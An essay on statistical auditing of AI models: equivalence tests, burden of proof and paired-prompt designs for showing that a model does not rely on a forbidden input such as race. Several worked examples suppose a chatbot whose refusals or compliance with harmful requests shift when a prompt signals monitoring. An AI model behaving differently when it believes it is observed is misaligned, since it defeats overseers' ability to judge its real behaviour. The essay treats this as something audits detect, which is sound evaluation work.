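# How to show that an AI model does not rely on a forbidden input

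## Why finding no reliance does not show that there is none

Auditors of AI models sometimes have to show that a model does not use some piece of information. A lender may have to show that its credit model ignores race. A developer may have to show that a chatbot behaves the same way whether or not a prompt contains signs that somebody is monitoring it. Information that must not affect a model's behaviour is a *forbidden input*. A model *relies* on a forbidden input if changing that input, while everything else stays fixed, changes what the model does. To look for reliance, an auditor usually varies the forbidden input, compares the outputs and runs a statistical test on the difference. This works well enough for showing reliance but badly for showing its absence, because an auditor with too little data will probably find no difference whether or not the model relies on the input.

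### Two audits with the same p-value

In an invented example, a model reads job applications and recommends some of the applicants for interview. Two auditors each test it by randomly giving every application a name that suggests either a Black or a white applicant, then comparing how often the model recommends an interview. The small audit has 50 applications of each kind, and the model recommends 20 with Black-sounding names (40 percent) and 24 with white-sounding names (48 percent). The large audit has 10,000 of each kind, and the model recommends 4,400 with Black-sounding names (44 percent) and 4,457 with white-sounding names (about 44.6 percent). Both auditors report "no significant difference".

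The phrase comes from significance testing. The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the name makes no difference to the recommendation rate. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05 and call the result significant. In this example both audits give a p-value of 0.42, so neither auditor can reject the null hypothesis. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 42 percent chance of being true, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that it is true.

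The two audits differ in their *confidence intervals*, roughly the ranges of true gaps compatible with their data. A method for computing 95 percent intervals should capture the true value in 95 percent of repetitions. The small audit's interval runs from 11 points in favour of Black-sounding names to 27 points in favour of white-sounding names, so its data are compatible with gross discrimination in either direction. The large audit's interval runs from 0.8 points to 1.9 points, so its data are not compatible with gross discrimination.

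The 0.05 threshold limits the chance of a false positive, declaring reliance where there is none, to 5 percent. It does not limit the chance of a false negative, missing reliance that exists. That chance depends on the *power* of the test, the probability that the test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose the model's true recommendation rates were 40 percent for one kind of application and 50 percent for the other, a gap that most people would find alarming. An audit with 50 applications of each kind would reach significance only about 17 percent of the time, so "no significant difference" would be the likely result whether or not the model discriminated. With 10,000 of each kind, an auditor would detect even a three-point gap about 99 percent of the time.

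Medical researchers have been making this mistake for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value was above 0.05. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5 percent chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. A test with a 0.05 threshold also gives a significant result about 5 percent of the time when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two situations. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

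The error can do damage when many studies repeat it. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Taken together, the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in mortality, but only five were statistically significant on their own, so doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. Similarly, a dozen small audits might each report no reliance, yet together contain strong evidence of it. The misreading has persisted. In 2016 Greenland, Senn, Altman and four colleagues published *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations of these terms.

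Low power usually comes from small samples, but a faulty calculation can also cause it. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined premiums that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois to look for *proxies*, permitted inputs that carry information about a forbidden one. Their test compares the weight on a suspected proxy in two regressions, one that includes the protected attribute and one that leaves it out. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices. The test flags none of the 34 insurers with that formula and 16 with the corrected one. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration and do not judge any insurer.

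### Reversing the presumption

The remedy is to swap the hypotheses. The auditor starts by assuming that the model relies on the forbidden input by at least a stated amount, the *margin*, and passes the model only if the data justify rejecting that assumption. Statisticians call this an *equivalence test*. The standard version uses two one-sided tests (TOST), which together rule out a gap that is too large in either direction.

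With a margin of five points, the small audit does not pass, because gaps of 10 or 20 points remain plausible. Only the large audit passes, since all of its plausible gaps are within two points of zero.

The swap also changes the effect of a larger sample. In a significance test, more data makes any model that is not perfectly neutral more likely to fail. With a million applications of each kind, an observed gap of a fifth of a percentage point would give a p-value of about 0.004, and the auditor would report a significant difference that may be too small to matter. Huang and Hooker criticize the tests used for pricing because small samples miss real violations and very large ones flag trivial gaps. In an equivalence test, more data narrows the interval and makes it easier for a model with negligible reliance to pass.

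The 5 percent limit now applies to the chance of passing a model whose reliance reaches the margin, while the chance of withholding a pass from an acceptable model has no fixed limit. Power here is the probability that an acceptable model passes. With few records, an acceptable model may well not pass, which seems harsh if the only other verdict is "fail". Huang and Hooker therefore use three verdicts. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to further data collection. The small hiring audit belongs in this last category.

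### Who has to bring the evidence

The choice of null hypothesis is also a choice about who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, set this out formally. They write a legal or ethical requirement as a function *g* of the model *f*, and they call the model compliant when *g(f)* ≤ 0. If the rule is that selection rates for two groups may differ by at most η, then

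*g(f)* = |selection rate in group 1 − selection rate in group 2| − η.

An auditor can presume compliance, and test

H₀: *g(f)* ≤ 0 against H₁: *g(f)* > 0,

or presume non-compliance, and test

J₀: *g(f)* > 0 against J₁: *g(f)* ≤ 0.

The auditor asks the same question about the model under either presumption, but the result differs when there is little evidence. Under the presumption of compliance, the model is still treated as compliant, so the auditor must find enough data to prove a violation, and the company that provides the model gains by handing over as little as it can. Under the presumption of non-compliance, the model goes without approval, so the provider wants the auditor to have plenty of data, and the auditor can wait for it.

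Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they do not specify a null hypothesis or say what period the data must cover. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by releasing a short stretch of records. A significant result can also only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so the audit of a perfectly fair tool would never become significant, false alarms aside, no matter how many records the employer supplied.

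The argument about incentives is convincing about how much evidence a provider will supply, but less so about how good that evidence will be. A provider who bears the burden of proof wants to supply evidence that favours it, and Local Law 144 lets employers leave out some historical data as long as they disclose the choice. Cen and Alur list resistance to manipulation among the open problems.

They also do not claim that one presumption is always right, and they adopt the presumption of compliance for the rest of their analysis. That seems reasonable, since an authority that wants to punish a firm for discrimination should probably have to prove the discrimination. But a firm that claims its model ignores race should have to prove that claim.

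### A certificate for failing to reject

Even specialists in auditing can make this error. Early in 2026, Tang, Xie and colleagues proposed a method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* for what they call certification, which is meant to verify that a model is fair, and flagging, which is meant to pick out the groups it treats differently. The method uses empirical likelihood, which measures how much the observed records must be reweighted to remove the disparities between groups. The more reweighting this takes, the smaller the p-value. The method does not require the auditor to assume a particular distribution for the data, and in simulations it was faster and more accurate than the bootstrap method they compared it with.

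The problem is how they use the p-value. For certification, the null hypothesis is that every group's disparity is exactly zero. Their Algorithm 1 returns "Model unfairness certified" if the p-value is below the threshold, and "Model fairness certified" otherwise.

A rule of this form would certify the hiring model based on the small audit, which had a p-value of 0.42. If the true gap were ten points, an auditor with 50 applications of each kind would certify the model about five times in six. The procedure limits how often an exactly fair model is denied a certificate, but not how often an unfair model receives one. The provider of an unfair model can therefore improve its chances of certification by supplying less data.

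Tang and colleagues discuss tolerances and power only for flagging. The auditor specifies an acceptable disparity, and they prove that the probability of flagging a group beyond it approaches one as the sample grows. They still presume that a group is within the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. For certification, their simulations use samples of 2,000 to 8,000 and measure how often the confidence region contains the true disparities, not how often an unfair model is certified. With samples that large and only a few groups, a certificate might be useful in practice, but the algorithm sets no minimum sample size. They acknowledge that their large-sample theory is less reliable in small subgroups, but do not conclude that small subgroups are also the easiest to certify.

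They do the same in their data analysis. They apply the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend, and ask whether a high score is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. For Black defendants as a whole, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.8 to 5.8 points, so the method finds a disparity. For some subgroups the interval includes zero, and they describe the predictions for those groups as "parity-consistent", although an interval that includes zero can also include large gaps.

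The paper already contains the parts of an equivalence test, but Tang and colleagues use them only to flag groups. One of its one-sided tests has the null hypothesis that a disparity is at least as large as a chosen value, and another has the null hypothesis that it is at most a chosen value. An auditor who rejected both "at least +5 points" and "at most −5 points" would have shown that the disparity lies between −5 and +5 points.

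In October 2026, three of the four authors published *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. Tang, Xie and Zhu list the earlier paper among those that take zero disparity as the benchmark, and they build a stated tolerance into the main test. They are also more careful about what the test shows. They now say that an auditor can certify a violation, and that when the test does not reject, the evidence is insufficient. They add a separate screening test for cases where a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. At the settings they use, the more sensitive version of that test should raise an alarm about 13 percent of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, compared with 5 percent for the main test. These changes help auditors look for violations, but they do not produce evidence of compliance, because the null hypothesis is still that the disparity lies within the tolerance.

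### Why the margin cannot be zero

An equivalence test needs a margin because no amount of sampling can prove that a model does not rely on the forbidden input at all. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs of prompts, the two versions in each pair differing only in the forbidden input, and the outcome never changes. A model whose outcome changes on one pair in 1,000 would produce the same result 37 percent of the time, and one whose outcome changes on one pair in 100,000 would produce it 99 percent of the time. A larger sample lowers the rate of reliance that can go undetected, but never to zero.

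For any test of this kind on a finite sample, the probability of passing varies smoothly with the true amount of reliance, so a model with a trace of reliance passes almost exactly as often as a model with none. If the auditor insists that no model with any reliance, however slight, may pass more than 5 percent of the time, then a model with no reliance cannot pass more than 5 percent of the time either. The auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and passing 5 percent of models at random.

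Altman and Bland also conceded that "we can never prove the absence of a relation". By sampling, an auditor can show only that reliance is smaller than some stated amount. Someone has to choose that amount before seeing the results, and the choice depends on how much harm a given degree of reliance would do, which cannot be determined from the audit data.

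## Defining what it means for a model not to rely on an input

Before choosing a margin, an auditor has to decide what the margin applies to. "The model does not use race" can mean at least five things, and a model can satisfy one of them while violating another. In the formulas below, *R* is the model's output, *A* is the forbidden input, *X* is everything else the model receives, and P is probability.

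### Five claims that sound alike

The simplest claim is that the model never receives the forbidden input, so its output depends on the other inputs alone:

*R* = *f*(*X*).

A lender can make this true by deleting a column from its data. Machine learning researchers call this *fairness through unawareness* and have long criticized it as insufficient, although *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) argues that it can still reduce discrimination. The remaining data may carry the same information as the deleted column. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, so it is either 1 or 4. A model that outputs the feature never sees the attribute. But if a firm accepts everybody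 whose output is above 1.5, it accepts half of the people whose attribute is 4 and nobody whose attribute is 1.

That gap in acceptance rates violates a different claim, that outcomes do not differ between groups:

P(*R* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*R* = 1 | *A* = *b*).

*Demographic parity* means that each group receives favorable decisions at the same rate. An auditor can check it from past decisions, but a model can satisfy it while using the attribute directly. Suppose that women who apply to a lender have credit scores ten points higher than men on average, with the same spread, and that the lender's model subtracts ten points from every woman's score. Women and men then get loans at the same rate, although any woman would score ten points higher if she were listed as a man. Unequal rates also don't prove that the attribute was used. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a lower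 share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their rate was slightly higher.

The lender's model violates the claim that the output does not change when only the forbidden input changes. For every setting *x* of the other inputs,

P(*R* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*), *X* = *x*) = P(*R* = 1 | do(*A* = *b*), *X* = *x*).

Here "do" means that somebody sets the input to that value, instead of looking for cases that already have it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, adapt this to chatbots. They write a prompt as *T*(*C*, *a*), a template that combines the content *C* with words that express the attribute *a*. Two good answers can use different words, so they compare only *H*(*Y*), the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer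 *Y*. For every such behaviour *h*, they require

P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *T*(*C*, *a*)) ≈ P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *T*(*C*, *b*)).

A model can pass this test and still recover the attribute through a proxy. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define the absence of *proxy discrimination* by an intervention on the proxy *Q*:

P(*R* | do(*Q* = *q*)) = P(*R* | do(*Q* = *q′*)) for all *q* and *q′*.

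In this formula, the other inputs respond to the proxy as they would in the world. Suppose the proxy is an applicant's neighbourhood, scored as a number, and each extra point adds β to the applicant's savings. If the model gives neighbourhood a weight of *v* and savings a weight of *w*, one point of neighbourhood changes the output by *v* + *w*β. Deleting neighbourhood from the data sets *v* to zero but leaves *w*β, so a model that never receives the proxy can still fail. To remove the whole influence and pass, the developer has to set *v* = −*w*β, which requires giving the model the proxy.

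Equal outcomes do not rule out a proxy either. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features. One group has values between −3 and −1 on the first feature and around 2 on the second, and the other group has these ranges swapped. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, even though either feature alone reveals a person's group almost perfectly and changes the output.

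Finally, a model may represent the forbidden input internally without acting on it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers signed prompts to a small Llama model with men's or women's names. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, identified the name's gender much better than chance, but the names had no effect on the outputs. This claim has no standard formula. It combines the equation for changing only the input with the observation that something inside the model predicts *A*. The experiment also illustrates the proxy problem, because a writing style typical of women or of men did change the outputs.

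### Why reliance means an effect of changing the input

People who ask whether a model uses race usually want to know whether race affects what the model does. Records of past decisions are generally not enough to answer this causal question. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this for a related question, whether an attribute influences a prediction by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. A causal structure with such an influence and one without it can produce identical data, so no statistic calculated from the data can distinguish them.

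Researchers who study human decisions cannot assign an applicant's race at random, so they use *audit studies* instead. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, interprets most of these as attempts to test *blindness*, meaning that the decision maker does not directly use the sensitive attribute. In the best-known audit study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to lead to a callback. An auditor of an AI model can run the same experiment thousands of times in an afternoon, on the model that makes the decisions.

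There is good reason to define reliance by intervention, but the definition is narrow. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept even simple proxies for race, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, the same within each pair. According to the chapter, this design probably underestimates how much morally irrelevant characteristics matter. Similarly, a hiring model that infers race from the address and ignores the name would pass an audit that changes only the name.

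### Changing only the input in a text

Changing one input is trivial in a table of numbers, but in a text it may not be clear what the change would be. In another study that the chapter describes, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships to bargain for the same car models. The testers had similar ages, education, clothes and rented cars, and they followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Ayres and Siegelman did not try to equalize accents, though, and the chapter defends this because an accent is part of how people understand race. Someone who also counts clothing as part of race would have designed the study differently, so there may be no neutral definition of "identical except for race".

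Names have a similar problem. Employers who preferred white-sounding names may have been reacting to familiarity or to presumed social class. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), human raters read 56 percent of the Black-sounding names as lower in status. Language models in the same study read between 0 and 93 percent of them that way, depending on the model, and no model read a white-sounding name as lower in status. To isolate race, an auditor would have to choose names that differ in perceived race but match in perceived class.

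An audit's conclusion can also depend on which cue the auditor uses to signal the attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as names and past conversations. Different sources of the same kind of cue had very similar effects, with an average correlation of about 0.97 in one model, but different kinds of cue for the same group led to inconsistent conclusions about bias. Auditors who test only names therefore need further evidence to extend their conclusions from names to race.

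An edit meant to change one attribute of an input also makes incidental changes to its wording, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every such edit a compound treatment. In *Compared to What?*, they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1 percent. The amount of editing also matters. One model changed 6 percent of its answers about whether patients could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when they altered 60 percent.

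Suppose an auditor adds the sentence "This conversation will be reviewed by staff" to a prompt. This introduces a monitoring cue, but it also makes the prompt longer and more formal. It is fairer to compare the edited prompt with the original plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length and tone than with the original alone. Yang and colleagues use both a fixed irrelevant sentence and paraphrases that match the size of the edit. In their reanalysis of a medical benchmark, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant excess over the matched paraphrases, and none of the 5 involved gender.

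Comparing the edit with a paraphrase helps avoid falsely accusing a model of reliance, but it needs care when the aim is to show that there is none. Their null hypothesis is that the edit has no more effect than a paraphrase, so a non-significant result means only that the test found no evidence of a larger effect, as they acknowledge. A paraphrase that alters the meaning also raises the baseline and makes the model look better. If changing a patient's gender changes the treatment, it is little reassurance that rewording the question does so just as often, particularly if the treatment changes caused by gender mostly go in one direction. An auditor who wants to show non-reliance should estimate the effect of the forbidden input itself, with several wordings, and check that it stays below the margin in each.

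### Averages, subgroups and single prompts

For a given prompt *x* and a yes-or-no outcome, the effect of the forbidden input is the difference that it makes to the probability of "yes":

δ(*x*) = P(yes | *x* with the input) − P(yes | *x* without it).

A claim of non-reliance with a margin *m* can restrict this in different ways:

- On average, |mean of δ(*x*) over all prompts| < *m*.
- In every subgroup or context *g*, |mean of δ(*x*) over prompts in *g*| < *m*.
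- On any single prompt, |δ(*x*)| < *m* for every *x*.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it. For example, a chatbot might refuse every prompt in a set with probability 30 percent. When the auditor adds a monitoring cue, the probability rises to 40 percent for the medical prompts, which make up half the set, and falls to 20 percent for the legal prompts, which make up the other half. The average effect is zero, so the model would satisfy the average condition for any margin, even though the cue changes the probability of refusal by ten percentage points on every prompt. More data would only make the auditor more confident that the average effect is zero. Reporting medical and legal prompts separately would reveal the effect, but splitting by topic would not help if increases and decreases were evenly mixed within each topic.

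*Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (Maughan and Near, 2020) notes that a model with good group averages can still make blatantly unfair predictions about particular people. It proposes measuring the effect on a single prediction by the partial derivative |∂*F*/∂*a*|, the rate at which the output *F* changes as the protected attribute *a* changes slightly. This takes little computation, but it describes the effect of a tiny change at one point, while a real attribute may have only a few possible values. Its scale also varies from model to model, so a margin chosen for one model means little for another. For an audit, switching the attribute and running the model again is more direct.

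The right condition depends on the harm. A condition on the average effect may be enough if the concern is that a group as a whole gets fewer interviews. It is not enough when the input is a cue that the model is being monitored, because a model that behaves better under observation only on dangerous requests could have an average effect close to zero. The single-prompt condition is the most attractive but the hardest to support, because the auditor cannot run every prompt. Testing a random sample of prompts can at most show that large effects are rare.

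### The model's own randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of an identical prompt can end differently. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in an AI agent that takes invented patients through triage, tests and prescribing. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care (2.2 percent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9 percent). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

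These rerun rates are the baseline for the *discordance rate*, the share of paired prompts on which the two versions give different outcomes. If an auditor changed the patient's race and 8 percent of the first agent's decisions changed, that would be no more than the agent's usual inconsistency. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses this baseline in an audit of pain treatment because nobody can attribute a discordance rate below it to the demographic change. That reasoning is correct, but the demographic change could still have had an effect.

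Bellibatlu and colleagues show why. Suppose the probability of "yes" on some prompt is *p*₀ in the original version and *p*₁ in the changed version. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀), and two runs of the changed version disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁). One run of each disagrees with probability

*p*₀(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) = [average of the two rerun rates] + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

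The effect enters the discordance rate only as a square, so a difference of ten percentage points adds just one point. If the auditor measures the baseline by rerunning only the original version, the discordance rate can fall below that baseline even when the input has an effect. For example, with *p*₀ = 0.6 and *p*₁ = 0.7, the original and the changed version disagree 46 percent of the time, while two runs of the original disagree 48 percent of the time.

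The chatbot with the monitoring cue is another such case. Two runs of the same prompt without the cue give different outcomes 42 percent of the time, and so do a run with the cue and a run without it. The average effect and the discordance rate both look normal, so to find the effect the auditor has to run both versions of each prompt many times and estimate δ(*x*) for each prompt, or at least for groups of prompts whose outcomes the cue shifts in the same direction. If only the average effect matters, one run of each version is enough, provided that the auditor has many prompts and records the direction of each change.

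The baseline can differ between two versions of a prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model that judged which of two answers was better reversed 2.0 percent of its verdicts on an unchanged rerun. When asked for only a label, it reversed at most 0.4 percent. Setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero does not always make its decisions consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own machines gave consistent decisions, but a model hosted by a provider did not.

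A discordance rate above the rerun baseline also doesn't show which part of an edit mattered. Yang and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model. The edit's effect exceeded the model's own randomness in 14 of them, but exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase in only 2 of those 14.

### What a complete claim has to name

In drug trials, researchers call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. An audit needs one too, and for the hiring model it might look like this:

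| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use on 1 December 2026, with the employer's usual instructions and temperature |
| Input | The applicant's name, from lists that differ in perceived race but match in perceived class |
| Outcome | Whether the model recommends an interview |
| Prompt population | Applications for office jobs that the employer received in 2026 |
| Effect measure | The difference in recommendation rates, overall and for each type of job |
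| Permitted proxies | Address, school and work history, which stay the same in both versions |

The version matters because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines how fairness audits of such models go out of date. It asked models to assess a start-up pitch from founders with different names, genders and universities. It ran each of 216 combinations 25 times, so each new audit of a model takes 5,400 runs.

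A result for one outcome may not hold for another. Demir and colleagues trained a model to predict nearly the same next word for both versions of a prompt. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests of bias, but still inserted phrases about the person's race or gender in longer answers. The population of prompts also matters, because the attribute should change the answer to some of them. For example, a good answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's sex. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of about 2,500 pairs by whether the attribute should matter, though they admit that these labels are contestable.

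Whether a model appears to rely on an input can depend on how the effect is measured. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor", a measure of how strongly the model favours that answer, by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer because most biographies were far from the borderline. An employer who uses only the final answer could reasonably call the effect negligible, but one who ranks applicants by their log-odds could not.

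Auditors need to list the proxies because there is no agreed definition of proxy discrimination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the existing definitions, which variously depend on statistical association, causal effect and intention, and concludes that no single one is clearly correct. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term *resolving variable* for a variable that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. The data cannot determine which variables qualify, and the law has its own rules about this. But an auditor who changes only the name effectively permits every proxy left in place, whether or not they mean to.

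## Running an equivalence test on paired prompts

Once an auditor has a complete claim and a margin, the test takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot treats harmful requests the same way whether or not the prompt contains a monitoring cue. The developer and the auditor agree on a margin of two percentage points. The auditor then writes 2,000 harmful requests, each in one version with the cue and one without, runs each version once, and counts compliance as the bad outcome. The chatbot complies only with the cue in 70 pairs and only without it in 60, and the outcome is the same in the other 1,870. The claim covers only the average effect, so the auditor would still have to check subgroups for effects that cancel out.

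### The difference and its standard error

The auditor scores a pair +1 if the chatbot complies only with the cue, −1 if it complies only without it, and 0 if the outcomes match. The mean score is the estimated effect of the cue:

*D* = (70 − 60) / 2,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty of this estimate depends on the variance of the scores, which is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. A squared score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so the mean of the squares is the discordance rate, *p*d = 130/2,000 = 6.5 percent. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect, is therefore

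SE = √[(*p*d − *D*²) / *n*] = √[(0.065 − 0.005²) / 2,000] ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57 points.

The overall compliance rate does not appear in this formula, which is the main advantage of pairing. If the auditor used different requests for the two versions, the variance would be about 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the compliance rate. At a 20 percent compliance rate, that is 0.32 instead of 0.065, so the auditor would need about five times as many requests for each version.

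The calculation treats the estimate as normally distributed, which is reasonable with 130 discordant pairs but not with only a few. With none, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The auditor needs a different method in both of these cases.

### Two tests, one against each margin

TOST comes from drug regulation. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, needed a way to decide whether a generic drug reaches the blood in the same amount as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, split the hypothesis of an unacceptable difference in two. With Δ for the true effect and *m* for the margin, these are

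H₀₁: Δ ≤ −*m* and H₀₂: Δ ≥ +*m*.

The auditor rejects H₀₁ if the estimate is far enough above −*m*, and H₀₂ if it is far enough below +*m*:

(*D* + *m*) / SE ≥ 1.645 and (*m* − *D*) / SE ≥ 1.645.

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5 percent of cases, so each test has a 5 percent error rate when the true difference lies exactly at its margin. In the example, the two values are (0.5 + 2)/0.57 = 4.39 and (2 − 0.5)/0.57 = 2.63. Both exceed 1.645, so the chatbot passes. The p-values are about 0.000006 and 0.004, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) notes that only the larger one needs to be reported. With a margin of one point, the values would be 2.63 and 0.88. The second is below 1.645 (p = 0.19), so the chatbot would not pass.

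Each of the two tests can keep its 5 percent threshold because the auditor has to reject both hypotheses to pass the chatbot. Running two tests often calls for a stricter threshold when one success is enough, since each test then adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose the cue raises compliance by two points or more. The chatbot can then pass only if the test against +2 gives a false positive, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, and having to reject −2 as well cannot raise that chance. The same holds if the cue lowers compliance by two points or more. The true effect cannot be at both ends at once, so the overall chance of wrongly passing the chatbot is at most 5 percent. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger and Hsu (1996) used the concept in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* to unify the methods for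 comparing drugs.

Rearranging the two conditions gives

*D* − 1.645 SE ≥ −*m* and *D* + 1.645 SE ≤ +*m*.

The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90 percent confidence interval, here −0.44 to 1.44 points. A model therefore passes TOST exactly when its 90 percent interval lies within the margins. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because it leaves out 5 percent at each end. Berger and Hsu warn against assuming that every equivalence test with a 5 percent error rate corresponds to a 90 percent interval. For example, a 90 percent interval that left out 2 percent at one end and 8 percent at the other could pass an unacceptable model 8 percent of the time.

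The interval also gives the *exclusion bound*, the smallest margin at which the data would have passed the test, which is 1.44 points here. This bound is useful to report, but it cannot replace a margin that the auditor set in advance.

### Why a significance test with high power is not enough

An auditor can run an ordinary significance test on the same pairs. The table shows four possible results, all with a discordance rate of 6.5 percent.

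| Pairs | Bad only with cue / only without | p-value for "no effect" | 90% interval (points) | Margin ±2 | Margin ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 / 6 | 0.78 | −2.5 to 3.5 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 70 / 60 | 0.38 | −0.44 to 1.44 | Pass | Undecided |
| 20,000 | 700 / 600 | 0.006 | 0.20 to 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| 2,000 | 100 / 30 | below 0.001 | 2.6 to 4.4 | Fail | Fail |

The audit with 200 pairs has the highest p-value and the weakest evidence. The audit with 20,000 pairs finds an effect that is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than one point. Lakens lists this as one of four possible outcomes of running both tests: an effect can be equivalent to zero, different from zero, both or neither.

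Drug researchers once added a power condition to the ordinary test, an approach that Schuirmann showed has two faults. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference as large as the margin. The power condition was meant to keep studies from passing only because they were too small to detect a difference.

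Passing a product because the difference is not significant and the estimated power is at least 80 percent can let through unacceptable products too often. Suppose an auditor runs 1,276 pairs. In 50 of them the bad outcome occurs only with the cue, and in 33 it occurs only without the cue. The difference is 1.3 points with a p-value of 0.06, and the estimated power to detect a two-point effect is 80 percent, so the chatbot would pass. But the 90 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 2.5 points, so an effect above the two-point margin remains plausible. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum chance of a wrong pass rises from 6 percent in very small studies to 12 percent in moderately large ones, and approaches 20 percent as studies grow further.

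The other fault is that greater precision can turn a pass into a refusal. The audit with 20,000 pairs would be refused under this rule because its small effect is statistically significant, even though its interval is the narrowest in the table.

One weakness of TOST is that it never passes a model when the data are too noisy. With a discordance rate of 6.5 percent and a margin of two points, no result from fewer than 440 pairs can pass, even if the estimated effect is exactly zero. Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson proposed a more lenient test, whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. In Schuirmann's example, a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which rules out neither margin, would get a combined p-value of 0.04 and pass. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study". That objection seems decisive for an audit in which the developer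 bears the burden of proof.

### How many pairs the auditor needs

To plan an audit, the auditor chooses the power, here the probability that an acceptable model passes. Suppose the cue has no average effect. The chatbot passes if the estimate falls within *m* − 1.645 SE of zero. For 80 percent power, the estimate may fall outside this range 20 percent of the time. Because it can stray in either direction, that leaves 10 percent on each side, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.282 in 10 percent of cases. The range must therefore extend 1.282 standard errors each way:

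*m* − 1.645 SE = 1.282 SE.

When the true effect is zero, SE is √(*p*d/*n*), so

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*d / *m*².

With a discordance rate of 6.5 percent, the auditor needs 1,392 pairs for a margin of ±2 points and 5,567 for ±1, since halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. An audit with 2,000 pairs has a 94 percent chance of passing a chatbot with no average effect at ±2 points, but only a 9 percent chance at ±1. The example chatbot's failure to pass at ±1 would therefore be expected even if it had no average effect, so the failure is only weak evidence of one.

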